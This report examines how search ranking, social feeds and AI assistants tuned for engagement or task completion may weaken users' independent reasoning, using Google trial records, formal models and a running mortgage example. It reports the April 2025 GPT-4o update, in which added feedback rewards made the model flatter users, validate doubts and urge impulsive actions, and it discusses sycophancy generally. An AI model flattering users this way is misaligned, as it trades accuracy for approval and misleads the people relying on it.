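# How search engines and AI assistants built for engagement and task completion affect independent thinking

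## What is being optimised, and what independent thinking means

Search engines, social media feeds and AI assistants supply much of the information people use to form judgements, and the newest of them also supply finished judgements. Companies continually adjust these products to improve metrics such as clicks, return visits, thumbs-up ratings and completed tasks. None of these metrics shows whether the user did any thinking. Researchers in computer science, psychology, education and medicine have asked whether products tuned this way lead people to reason less for themselves, but they have often used the same words to mean different things.

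A question about refinancing a mortgage makes the products easier to compare. A homeowner owes $200,000, with 25 years to run at 7% interest. A lender offers a new loan at 6% for $5,000 in fees. Over the same 25 years, the monthly payment would fall from about $1,414 to $1,289, so the savings would cover the fees after 40 months. If the lender stretches the new loan to 30 years, the payment drops to about $1,199, but the homeowner would pay roughly $12,600 more in total, including the fees, than by keeping the old loan. Whether that is a bad deal depends on how long the homeowner will stay in the house and what they do with the monthly savings. Judging the offer takes some arithmetic and a little skepticism about the lower payment.

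### How each product fills the screen

Suppose the homeowner starts with a search engine. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes how its software sorts hundreds of billions of web pages and other items in a fraction of a second. The software estimates the intent behind the words, finds pages that match, and ranks them by signs of expertise and trustworthiness, such as links from other prominent sites. It also considers how easy the pages are to use, the searcher's location and settings, and aggregated data on how people interact with results. The homeowner gets a list of results, perhaps a lender's sales page, a payment calculator and a newspaper guide. To answer the question, the homeowner still has to open some pages, notice that the lender profits if they borrow, and put the numbers into the calculator.

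Many Google searches now show an *AI Overview*, a summary that Google's AI model writes, on the same page as that list. Google launched the feature in May 2024 and in March 2025 added AI Mode, a separate window with fuller answers, according to The Straits Times' *Google boosts news and link visibility in AI mode*. Search Engine Journal's *SERPs Stop Being The Default Between 2028 & 2030* (a SERP is a search engine results page) cites an estimate by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that AI Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by May 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. There is no industry standard for counting them, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

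According to Google's guide for website owners, the system produces these answers by retrieving pages from the ordinary search index and running a *query fan-out*, a set of simultaneous related searches. Google's example is a lawn full of weeds, for which the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". For the loan, they might cover the break-even point, typical fees and the effect of a longer term. The model then writes one answer from the retrieved pages and attaches links. In November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode and said the model's better fan-out leads to more links, but it gave no counts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. The homeowner may read only the paragraph, for which the software has already picked and reconciled the sources. If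 the paragraph omits the 30-year catch, the homeowner would have to click a link to find it.

It is easy to move from there to a conversation, and Chow (2026), in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, describes Google making it easier. The homeowner types the balance, rates and fees into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT and gets a recommendation with the calculations done, perhaps with an offer to draft a letter to the lender. The assistant may search the web, but it writes its reply word by word, and its training shapes the wording. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. They then adjust it using scores on its answers, which can come from people picking the better of two replies or from a program checking whether code runs.

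A feed needs no question at all. If the homeowner opens a social media app, the software predicts how this particular user will react to each candidate post and ranks the posts by a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × predicted chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × predicted chance of a reply) + …

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of further terms added. They drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The social network X has published part of its code, which predicts 15 reactions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that the release lacks information about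 the training data and the final model.

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A clip claiming that banks are hiding a refinancing trick has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29. A patient explanation of the break-even point has a 3% chance of a like and 0.5% of a reply, so it scores 0.08 and ranks below the clip. The calculation doesn't include accuracy unless the platform adds a term for it.

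### Objectives, proxies and reward signals

An *objective* is the quantity that a company trains or adjusts a system to increase. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designers actually want. The same measure is usually both. Watch time is an objective because the ranking software is designed to increase it, and a proxy because the company hopes it tracks satisfaction. Proxies for the same goal can move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that clicks fell in the short term, while retention, people's continuing choice to use the platform, rose in the long term.

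A *reward signal* is a score that developers use in training to make a model more likely to give some answers than others. The homeowner's thumbs-up could contribute to one, as a proxy for good advice about the loan. It would be a poor proxy if the homeowner pressed the button before noticing the extra five years of payments. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. Its example is next-word prediction, which overlaps only partly with the goal of building a product that gives people accurate and helpful information.

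The common claim that a company "optimises for engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective. A company may set it as a headline goal, as with daily active users. A team may try to improve it over six to twelve months, measuring progress against a group of users who did not receive the new features. The company may use it to decide whether to launch a feature, after an A/B test that compares the new version with the old on live users, typically for one or two weeks. Or the company may give it a weight in the ranking formula. A product can have clicks in its formula and long-term retention as its headline goal, so evidence about one level does not show what happens at another.

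### Two families of objective and two routes to less reasoning

*Engagement* means what users visibly do with a product, such as clicking, spending time, replying and returning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for actions on a single item and treat return visits separately as retention, but common usage covers both. *Task completion* means getting the user's request done, whether the user or the tool does the thinking. Optimising for engagement favours more use, whereas completing a task may reduce use. If a homeowner gets a verdict in thirty seconds and closes the app, the task has been completed with very little engagement.

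Real products often optimise for both engagement and task completion. People return to tools that finish their work, so completion can raise retention. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states an aim close to task completion but also needs customers to come back. Feeds also use signals other than engagement. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop already surveyed users about individual posts, with questions like "is this worth your time?". The answers are *stated preferences*, what people say they want when asked, while clicks are *revealed preferences*, what they choose in the moment.

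*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives the fullest account of how engagement could reduce reasoning. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so software predicts them better. A system that learns from behaviour therefore learns mostly from reactions, shows more of what provokes them, and collects more reactions to train on. The homeowner ends up watching alarming clips about banks instead of thinking through the loan. Lerman bases this framework on earlier studies of social media and does not test the whole loop. If people reward agreement, a chat assistant's training might similarly favour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The assistant would then tell a homeowner who is already keen on the new loan that it is a good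 idea.

Assistants built for task completion affect independent thinking differently, because the user does want to solve the problem but the assistant solves it first. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast such assistants with a mentor, who knows when to withhold help. They call current AI systems "short-sighted collaborators" that developers have optimised for instant and complete answers. Their experiments assumed this rather than tested it. The researchers gave the assistant each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the answer just by asking.

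The two routes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can look like a failure when judged by the measure used for the other. If an assistant asked the homeowner to estimate the break-even point before showing it, the conversation would take longer, but the homeowner might think more. Falling screen time is therefore a bad measure of whether people are reasoning more.

### What counts as independent thinking

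Philosophers and policymakers tend to discuss *autonomy*, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Independent thinking, as experiments measure it, is narrower and consists of four things a researcher can record.

- *Unassisted performance* is how well a person does a task when the tool is not available. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning and compared solve rates on three fraction problems that were identical for everyone.
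- *Persistence* is continuing to work on a hard problem instead of skipping it. The same experiments had a "skip" button and no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers read a skip as a choice not to engage. The measure is a little noisier than that, since pay did not depend on correct answers and some participants may simply have wanted to finish sooner.
- *Noticing and rejecting a wrong answer* requires trials on which the AI errs. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), compared people's accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The contrast separates people who check from people who copy, who look equally good as long as the AI is right.
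- *The range of sources consulted* shows up in browsing records, as the number of results a person opens or the number of different sites.

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A homeowner might catch a bad AI verdict on the loan but be unable to compute a break-even point alone. Another might compute it correctly after reading only the lender's page. A study that finds a change on one measure has therefore not shown a change on the others.

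*Cognitive offloading* is the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a mortgage calculator, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Bengio and colleagues note that it can free up mental resources and improve efficiency, but may also affect skills over the long term. Shaw and Nave use the term more strictly, as summarised in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper presenting a self-reflection tool for AI users. In their distinction, a person who offloads hands over a discrete task but keeps reasoning, while a person in *cognitive surrender* adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. For example, a homeowner is offloading if they let a calculator do the sums and then ask about the 30-year term, but has surrendered if they ask an AI whether to take the mortgage and sign because it said yes. *Delegation*, which means handing over a whole task including its reasoning, makes surrender easy but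 not inevitable, because people can still check work they did not do.

The period over which thinking is assessed matters as much as the measure used. Reasoning less on one occasion may do no harm, and for someone who refinances once in a lifetime it is probably sensible. Medical educators have names for the lasting harms, which Berzin and Topol introduced together, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability that someone already had. *Never-skilling* is the failure to build an ability because the AI did the work that would have developed it. They add *mis-skilling*, which is learning a distorted skill from the AI's mistakes. Experienced clinicians are also at risk of never-skilling, because they can still meet kinds of cases they have little practice with, much as an accountant may never have compared two mortgages.

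Deskilling and never-skilling require different studies. To show deskilling, researchers must measure people's ability before they get the tool and again later without it, as one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite did with tumour detection. To show never-skilling, they must compare learners who had the tool with similar learners who did not, using a later test that both groups take without AI. Records of what people did during a single session cannot show either effect.

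### The three links

The claim that objectives reduce independent thinking is a chain of three causal steps:

1. The objective shapes what appears on the screen.
2. What appears on the screen changes what the user does.
3. What the user does changes what the user can do later.

Evidence for the later steps does not by itself show that the objective caused them. Suppose homeowners who always ask an assistant become worse at judging loans. The objective would not be the cause if any competent assistant gave full answers simply because people ask for them. Liu and colleagues' second experiment offers a small sign that what people ask for matters. Everyone in the AI group had the same assistant, but 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, while 27% said they asked for hints or clarifications. Conversely, a company memo in favour of more engagement does not show whether anyone's reasoning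 suffered.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents and court records | Objective to screen | Reveal aims and design choices, seldom users' later abilities |
| Formal models | Any link, given the assumptions | Establish that an effect could occur |
| Field experiments on live products | Screen to behaviour; objective to screen if the platform randomises the ranking rule | Rarely include a test of ability |
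| Laboratory experiments | Screen to behaviour; behaviour to ability over a short period | Artificial tasks and brief exposure |
| Records of real use | Screen to behaviour and behaviour to ability, over months or years | No random assignment, so other changes can produce the same pattern |
| Surveys | What people believe about their own behaviour and ability | Faulty memory and self-flattery |
| Trials of systems built differently | Screen to behaviour and behaviour to ability, for rival designs | Researchers choose the design, so no commercial objective produced it |

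A single study of the whole chain, from training objective to unaided skill, would have to train two assistants on different objectives, randomly assign people to use one or the other, and test both groups months later without an assistant. Companies are best placed to do this, but a launch test of one or two weeks would miss a skill that fades over a year. Outside researchers mostly study one or two links at a time. For example, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, so it can track learning over a long period but has no control over who used AI.

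Evidence on AI is also recent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concern AI, and those rely overwhelmingly on self-reports. Its keyword searches ended in August 2025, before several of the larger experiments appeared. The review included only papers about harms, so it cannot show whether digital tools help or hurt thinking on balance.

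## What company documents and court records show about the objectives

Internal company records are the best evidence on the first link, between the objective and what appears on the screen. For search, the richest records come from the lawsuit that the US Department of Justice and 11 states filed in October 2020, accusing Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Google had to hand over internal slides and emails, and its engineers had to testify. Much of the case concerned whether Google's vast data on user clicks gave it an advantage no rival could match, so lawyers questioned witnesses closely about how clicks affect ranking.

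Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. At the 2023 trial, the government wanted user data to look indispensable, while Google wanted it to look like one of many inputs. By 2025, Judge Amit Mehta had ruled against Google and was choosing remedies, and Google's interest had partly reversed. It argued that sharing click data would let rivals copy its rankings. Many formulas and numbers are also blacked out in the public exhibits. The record therefore gives strong evidence of what Google measures and why, but weaker evidence of how much weight each measure carries.

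### How clicks enter a search ranking

Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, described how a Google search works in *Transcript of Bench Trial* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). A query can match as many as ten million pages. The software retrieves tens of thousands of them from its index and scores them on a set of *signals*, numbers that each capture one property of a page, such as how well its words match the query. It keeps the several hundred pages with the best scores, and machine-learning models then rescore them. A separate system decides which extra features to add to the results page.

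Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who spent many years working on click signals, named the three fundamental ones in a call with Google's lawyers and its expert witness. The U.S. Department of Justice published the notes as *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Google's engineers call them ABC:

- *Anchors* are the links that point to a page from other pages.
- *Body* means the terms in the page itself.
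- *Clicks* record how long users have historically stayed on a page before going back to the search results.

Google combines at least these three into a score for *topicality*, its estimate of how relevant a page is to a particular query.

Clicks count for little if the readers all come straight back, so the signal offers some protection against clickbait. But it can't distinguish a reader who understood a page from one who merely believed it. Suppose the homeowner with the 7% mortgage reads a lender's sales page for six minutes and applies for the 30-year loan. That visit looks like a success. If the homeowner instead leaves after 40 seconds to check the lender's figures on another site, the page looks worse, even though the homeowner is thinking more independently.

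*Logging & Ranking* (2023), a set of internal Google slides released at the trial, gives a similar example of a person who clicks on three results for one search. All three are probably bad, according to the slides, because three clicks suggest a hard query. That inference is reasonable for most searches, since a person looking for a phone number should not have to open three pages. But a careful reader also opens several results when looking into a contested question, and the number of sources a person consults is one measure of independent thinking. The slides do not claim that Google tries to stop people from comparing sources, and they warn that such readings are only statistical correlations. Still, a search engine that improves by this standard is one on which people need to open fewer pages.

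### NavBoost

The main system for storing these reactions is NavBoost, which dates from around 2005. In a second set of call notes, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak described it as a lookup table that links queries to documents and counts what users did with each pairing. It keeps separate counts by location and device type. For example, one entry might record how often people on phones in Ohio who searched for "refinance calculator" chose a particular bank's page.

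The system holds 13 months of these records, down from 18 until 2017. Nayak agreed at the trial that it "memorizes" past clicks, but whenever the government's lawyer described it as what picks the pages, he objected that it was only one factor. He pointed out that many documents have no clicks, so other signals must rank them. In his ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta noted that Google receives as much data in 13 months as Bing, Microsoft's search engine, receives in more than 17 years.

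A sister system called Glue does the same for everything on the results page other than ordinary links, such as maps, images and question boxes. It logs clicks, hovers and time spent on the page, and helps decide whether and where a feature appears. A faster version uses only the last 24 hours of logs and runs about ten minutes behind events. A 2018 Google document gives the example of the search "nice pictures". On the day of the attack in Nice, France, people who typed those words mostly wanted news and photographs from the city. The faster version would detect this from their behaviour and suppress the usual block of images.

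Clicks also help Google choose between versions of its software. Before it cut NavBoost's memory from 18 months to 13, Google ran several experiments. In one, it mixed the results of the two versions into a single list for live users and looked at which version's links they clicked. Clicks therefore work at two levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, as an ingredient in the ranking formula and as evidence in launch decisions.

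Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google, described the approach in his slides for a company meeting, *Q4 Search All Hands* (2016): "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He told staff that Google barely looks at documents beyond some basic properties, and instead watches how people react to them and memorises the responses. He called this account grossly simplified. He concluded that Google has to build interactions it can learn from as well as serve the current user, or it will serve the next person badly.

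Lehman was trying to win support for research on language understanding, and the search engine has changed since 2016. Google has added several machine-learning systems that handle meaning better, and Nayak said in January 2025 that the company was rethinking its search software from the ground up around large language models. Still, much of the older design seems to have survived. Kim reported the following month that engineers still set almost every signal by hand, choosing the thresholds themselves, so that they know what to fix when something breaks.

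A known flaw in learning from users' reactions is that people tend to click whatever is at the top. An early Google signal divided a link's clicks by the number of times it had appeared, so it favoured links that already ranked highly and kept them there. Nayak's example was the query "currency conversion", where the first link may be perfectly good but no better than the second. A Google engineer wrote a correction for position. Nayak also told the expert witness that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and "a poor proxy for enhancing user experience". Formal models of platforms that learn from behaviour start from the same flaw.

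### Human raters and page quality

Google checks what users do against the judgments of paid human raters, who score results or compare two sets of results side by side. The scores go into a metric that Google calls IS. The version at issue in the trial, IS4@5, covers the top five positions. Nayak testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point, which he considered a lot.

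The raters' scores affect the click systems directly. Professor Douglas Oard, a government witness, reproduced Google's summary of how it trains its ranking components in his slides (Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*). Google sets the adjustable parameters in NavBoost's formulas to the values that produce the rankings raters score highest. Two of the machine-learning systems get a final round of training on raters' scores, and a third, RankEmbed, is trained on both click logs and ratings. The slides on logging describe the same arrangement, in which engineers start with a small amount of "ground truth" about which results are good, look at how users behave around those results, and then treat the same behaviour elsewhere as a sign of quality.

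So ordinary search ranking uses clicks as an input, and much of its target is the raters' judgement. Lerman's account of software that learns from quick emotional reactions therefore fits a feed better than a search engine that calibrates click data against the ratings of people who have stopped to consider the results.

Oard quoted internal Google documents warning that raters may not understand technical queries, cannot judge how popular something is, and sometimes undervalue fresh results. One from 2021 advised staff to treat IS as an approximation of usefulness to the user and to look for "real user value" as well. Raters also assess the results rather than the people who read them, so they may well prefer a top result that gives a clear verdict on refinancing to a guide that teaches the reader to work out the break-even point.

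The second counterweight is page quality, which Google treats as a measure of trustworthiness. Kim started the team behind it about 17 years before his call, when search results were filling with articles from *content farms*, businesses that paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on every topic. Such pages could match a query's words perfectly and still be useless. The quality score mostly describes the site and changes little between queries, so popularity for one search isn't enough to give a badly sourced page a high score. One input is PageRank, which Kim described as a page's distance, through links, from a known good source. Mehta found that Google builds its quality measures largely from sources other than user data, though some minor components depend on it. Kim also said that people complain about page quality most and that AI makes the problem worse.

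Edward Fox, Google's expert witness at the trial, came closest to measuring how much the ranking would change without all those clicks. He compared Google's normal ranking with a version in which six components had learned from less user data. The raters' scores for the two differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing was 3.924 points, so on those figures the amount of user data explains about 3% of Google's lead.

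Oard objected that Google had retrained only six components, that Fox had never stated that Glue was among them, and that rater scores miss much of what user data contributes, including fresh results. His objections are fair, and Mehta, who had found that user data improves search quality at every stage, later ordered Google to share the logs behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors. Fox also varied the amount of click data but not the objective, a limit that neither expert had reason to discuss. Fox's result therefore does not show what a search engine would display if Google tuned it to something else, such as how well people can answer a question after reading.

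The record contains much less about AI-written answers. Mehta found that Google uses "Search data" to adapt its Gemini models for writing AI Overviews, but the government never established what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. Google had considered using clicks and queries in the models' initial training but decided the benefit was not worth the cost.

### Query growth

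The exhibits on Google's business goals concern a different measure, the total number of searches, or queries. More queries give Google more chances to show advertisements. An internal presentation from April 2019, *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), opened by stating that query growth was slowing and that growth in commercial queries was following closely. (OKR stands for "objectives and key results", a common format for company goals.)

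Two months earlier Ben Gomes, then head of search, had objected to the company's direction. In *Getting ridiculous* (2019), an email to colleagues, he agreed with a colleague that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought it was good to aspire to more queries and users, but that the search team was too involved with ads. He ended by saying he was concerned "that growth is all we are thinking about", according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

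Gomes objected to the metric itself because good search should answer people's questions in as few steps as possible, so a company that wants more queries could get them by making search worse. For instance, it could switch off spelling correction or hold back ranking improvements. Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse* recounts this warning and his testimony that he did not think Google would do it. The emails are good evidence that senior staff saw the conflict and argued about it, but not that anyone degraded the results.

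The documents do show that Google's objectives conflict. If the homeowner has to rephrase a search four times, that adds four queries to a total the commercial team wants to increase. The ranking engineers see the same four attempts as a sign of failure. Neither number has much to do with reasoning. Someone might search four times because the results are bad, or because the first answer raised a better question.

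### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

No court case has yet revealed an AI assistant's training in comparable detail. The closest source is OpenAI's account of sycophancy in ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which the company published a week after the failure. The account contains admissions that a company would not make lightly.

OpenAI trains such a model in stages, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After initial training on text, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses *reinforcement learning*, applying several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. They also cover whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour. The relative weight of these signals shapes the finished model.

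OpenAI's April update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the model even more sycophantic.

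A hypothetical calculation shows how reweighting alone can do this. Suppose the homeowner is keen on the new loan and asks for an opinion. A candid reply that points out the extra five years of payments scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a reply that congratulates the homeowner scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 10% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. If feedback has 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The ranking flips once feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

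OpenAI then put the update through its usual review. Its *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared questions before any user sees it, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. An A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Experienced staff also chat with each new model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

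The update had good numbers, but a few people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

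OpenAI's account implies but does not state a weakness in the A/B test. The metrics in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just added a thumbs-up signal to the training, so the test that the model passed partly measured the approval it had learned to earn. The human testers were useful because they were judging something other than approval.

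This is the clearest public case of a change in reward signals altering what a widely used assistant tells people. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported 500 million weekly users. The evidence doesn't isolate the cause, because several changes arrived at once and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with only the thumbs-up signal removed. OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer explanation a few days later, it attributed the problem to the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Neither explanation quantifies the increase in sycophancy or measures whether users reasoned worse during those few days, which is a question for experiments on agreeable assistants.

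The episode also shows that publishing a principle does not guarantee that a model will follow it, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. OpenAI conceded that its stated goals need evaluations to back them. It promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback, but planned to collect and use it differently, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

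### Finished tasks, return visits and habits

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that an agent can complete errands such as booking a doctor's appointment without the user opening the app. This is a commitment to task completion and a rejection of engagement measured by time spent or clicks.

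In the same statement, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The company expects that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul".

Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than time on screen, since people rarely keep going back to a tool that doesn't help them. But they don't show whether people find the tool useful or have come to depend on it. Two people might both use ChatGPT to check household finances. If one learns how to compare loans and needs it less each year, while the other stops doing any arithmetic and needs it for every bill, the second is the better customer by this metric. A company could pursue return visits with good intentions and still have no measure that would show when people are losing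 a skill. The risk is greatest for daily return, because few people have a new problem every day that they could not have handled alone.

In the same statement, OpenAI described one situation in which ChatGPT should withhold an answer. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI said this behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" was coming soon. It also introduced reminders during long sessions, which ask whether it is a good time for a break and offer the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Both measures leave room for the user's own judgement, but they usually don't apply to a homework problem or a loan calculation, which an assistant designed to complete requests will normally just do.

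By January 2026, OpenAI was describing its growth in terms closer to those of an ordinary consumer platform. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, wrote that daily and weekly active users were still reaching record highs. She wrote that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", usage becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the economics of the platform. The August statement had treated return visits as a sign that the product was useful, while Friar also treated them as a source of stable revenue. Both can be true, but only the revenue gives the company a reason to want habitual use for its own sake.

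OpenAI's sources of income reward different things. Subscriptions depend on people continuing to find the product worth paying for, while charges based on usage rise with the amount of work customers hand over. Friar also described a free tier supported by advertising and commerce. To explain the advertising, she wrote that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy, where to go and which option to choose, and that relevant options have real value when people are close to a decision, provided that the options are clearly labelled and useful. A lender would presumably pay well to appear when the homeowner is about to choose a loan.

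In the article, Friar discusses the business and does not explain whether active-user figures or responses to advertisements influence how OpenAI trains its models or which versions it launches.

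## Models of platforms that learn from what users do

Google treats a long visit to a page as a sign that the page was good, and OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Both assume that people's behaviour is a good guide to what they want. Company data can't easily show when this assumption fails, because the data consist of that same behaviour. In a formal model, researchers specify what users really want, so they can compare it with the behaviour the platform learns from.

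### The impulsive and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after watching a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may hope that someone will take the bowl away. The platform in their model likewise aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

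The user scrolls through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has two selves. The *impulsive self* reacts to the item on the screen. The *reflective self* looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then carries the user on to the next item before the reflective self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
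- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W more than the alternative. Then it has had enough, but it can't leave until the impulsive self loses interest, which takes an average of p/(1 − p) further items. Those items are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each. Therefore:

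expected session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The user wants 10 items, which together are worth 5 more than doing something else. The table shows what happens as the content gets more moreish and nothing else changes.

| p | Unwanted items | Expected session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
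| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

If a company raised p from 0.5 to 0.8 in an A/B test, sessions would lengthen by 27% and the test would look like a success, but the user's benefit would fall by three-quarters. The 19-item session in the last row would never happen, because the reflective self would foresee the loss and stay away. Sessions would therefore grow to 15 items and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

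A platform can't detect the problem in advance from session length, because different kinds of content can produce sessions of the same length. A 14-item session is worth 1 to the user when p = 0.8, but 7 when p = 0 and q is slightly higher, at about 0.93.

### When more engagement does mean more benefit

Platforms shouldn't simply minimise use, because people can use some kinds of content heavily without harm, just as a host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues express this with a *content manifold*, the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach with its available content. The platform can't see these three numbers, but it moves to a new point on the manifold when it changes features it can see, such as topic or length.

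On some manifolds, p stays at zero while q and v rise, so sessions lengthen and users benefit. Mixed cases are probably more common, since a gripping video can also be a good one. Suppose, in the example above, that each item's value rises with its moreishness p, from 1.5 at p = 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. As sessions lengthen, the net value to the user then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 at p = 0.68, when sessions last about 12 items. If the company keeps raising p until sessions reach 24 items, the net value falls to zero.

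Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement can go wrong in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the content that is best for the user. Or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second failure doesn't depend on impulse, so it can happen to someone who is concentrating hard on learning to compare mortgages. It is close to Gomes's worry that Google could get more queries by making search worse. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement leaves users close to the best they could get.

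Some evidence suggests that ranking items by users' behaviour can help them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings gave users substantial but uneven gains in *consumer surplus* (the value people get beyond what they pay) compared with showing everyone the bestsellers. Economists usually infer consumer surplus from people's choices, so the result is reassuring mainly for products where choices are a fair guide to what people want.

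### How a platform could find out

A platform that suspects it is serving chips can ask users how satisfied they were and check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. Researchers made a similar comparison in an audit of engagement against stated preferences. A platform can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answer with how much they spent. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), so it measures moreishness directly.

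Counting visitors also helps. Suppose W is 1.2 instead of 1 for some users because they have better things to do. They gain 1.8 from a visit at p = 0.5 but would lose 1.8 at p = 0.8, so at the higher value they leave. The average session among the remaining users still gets longer, so a company that tracks only time per visit would see progress and miss the departures unless it also counted active users.

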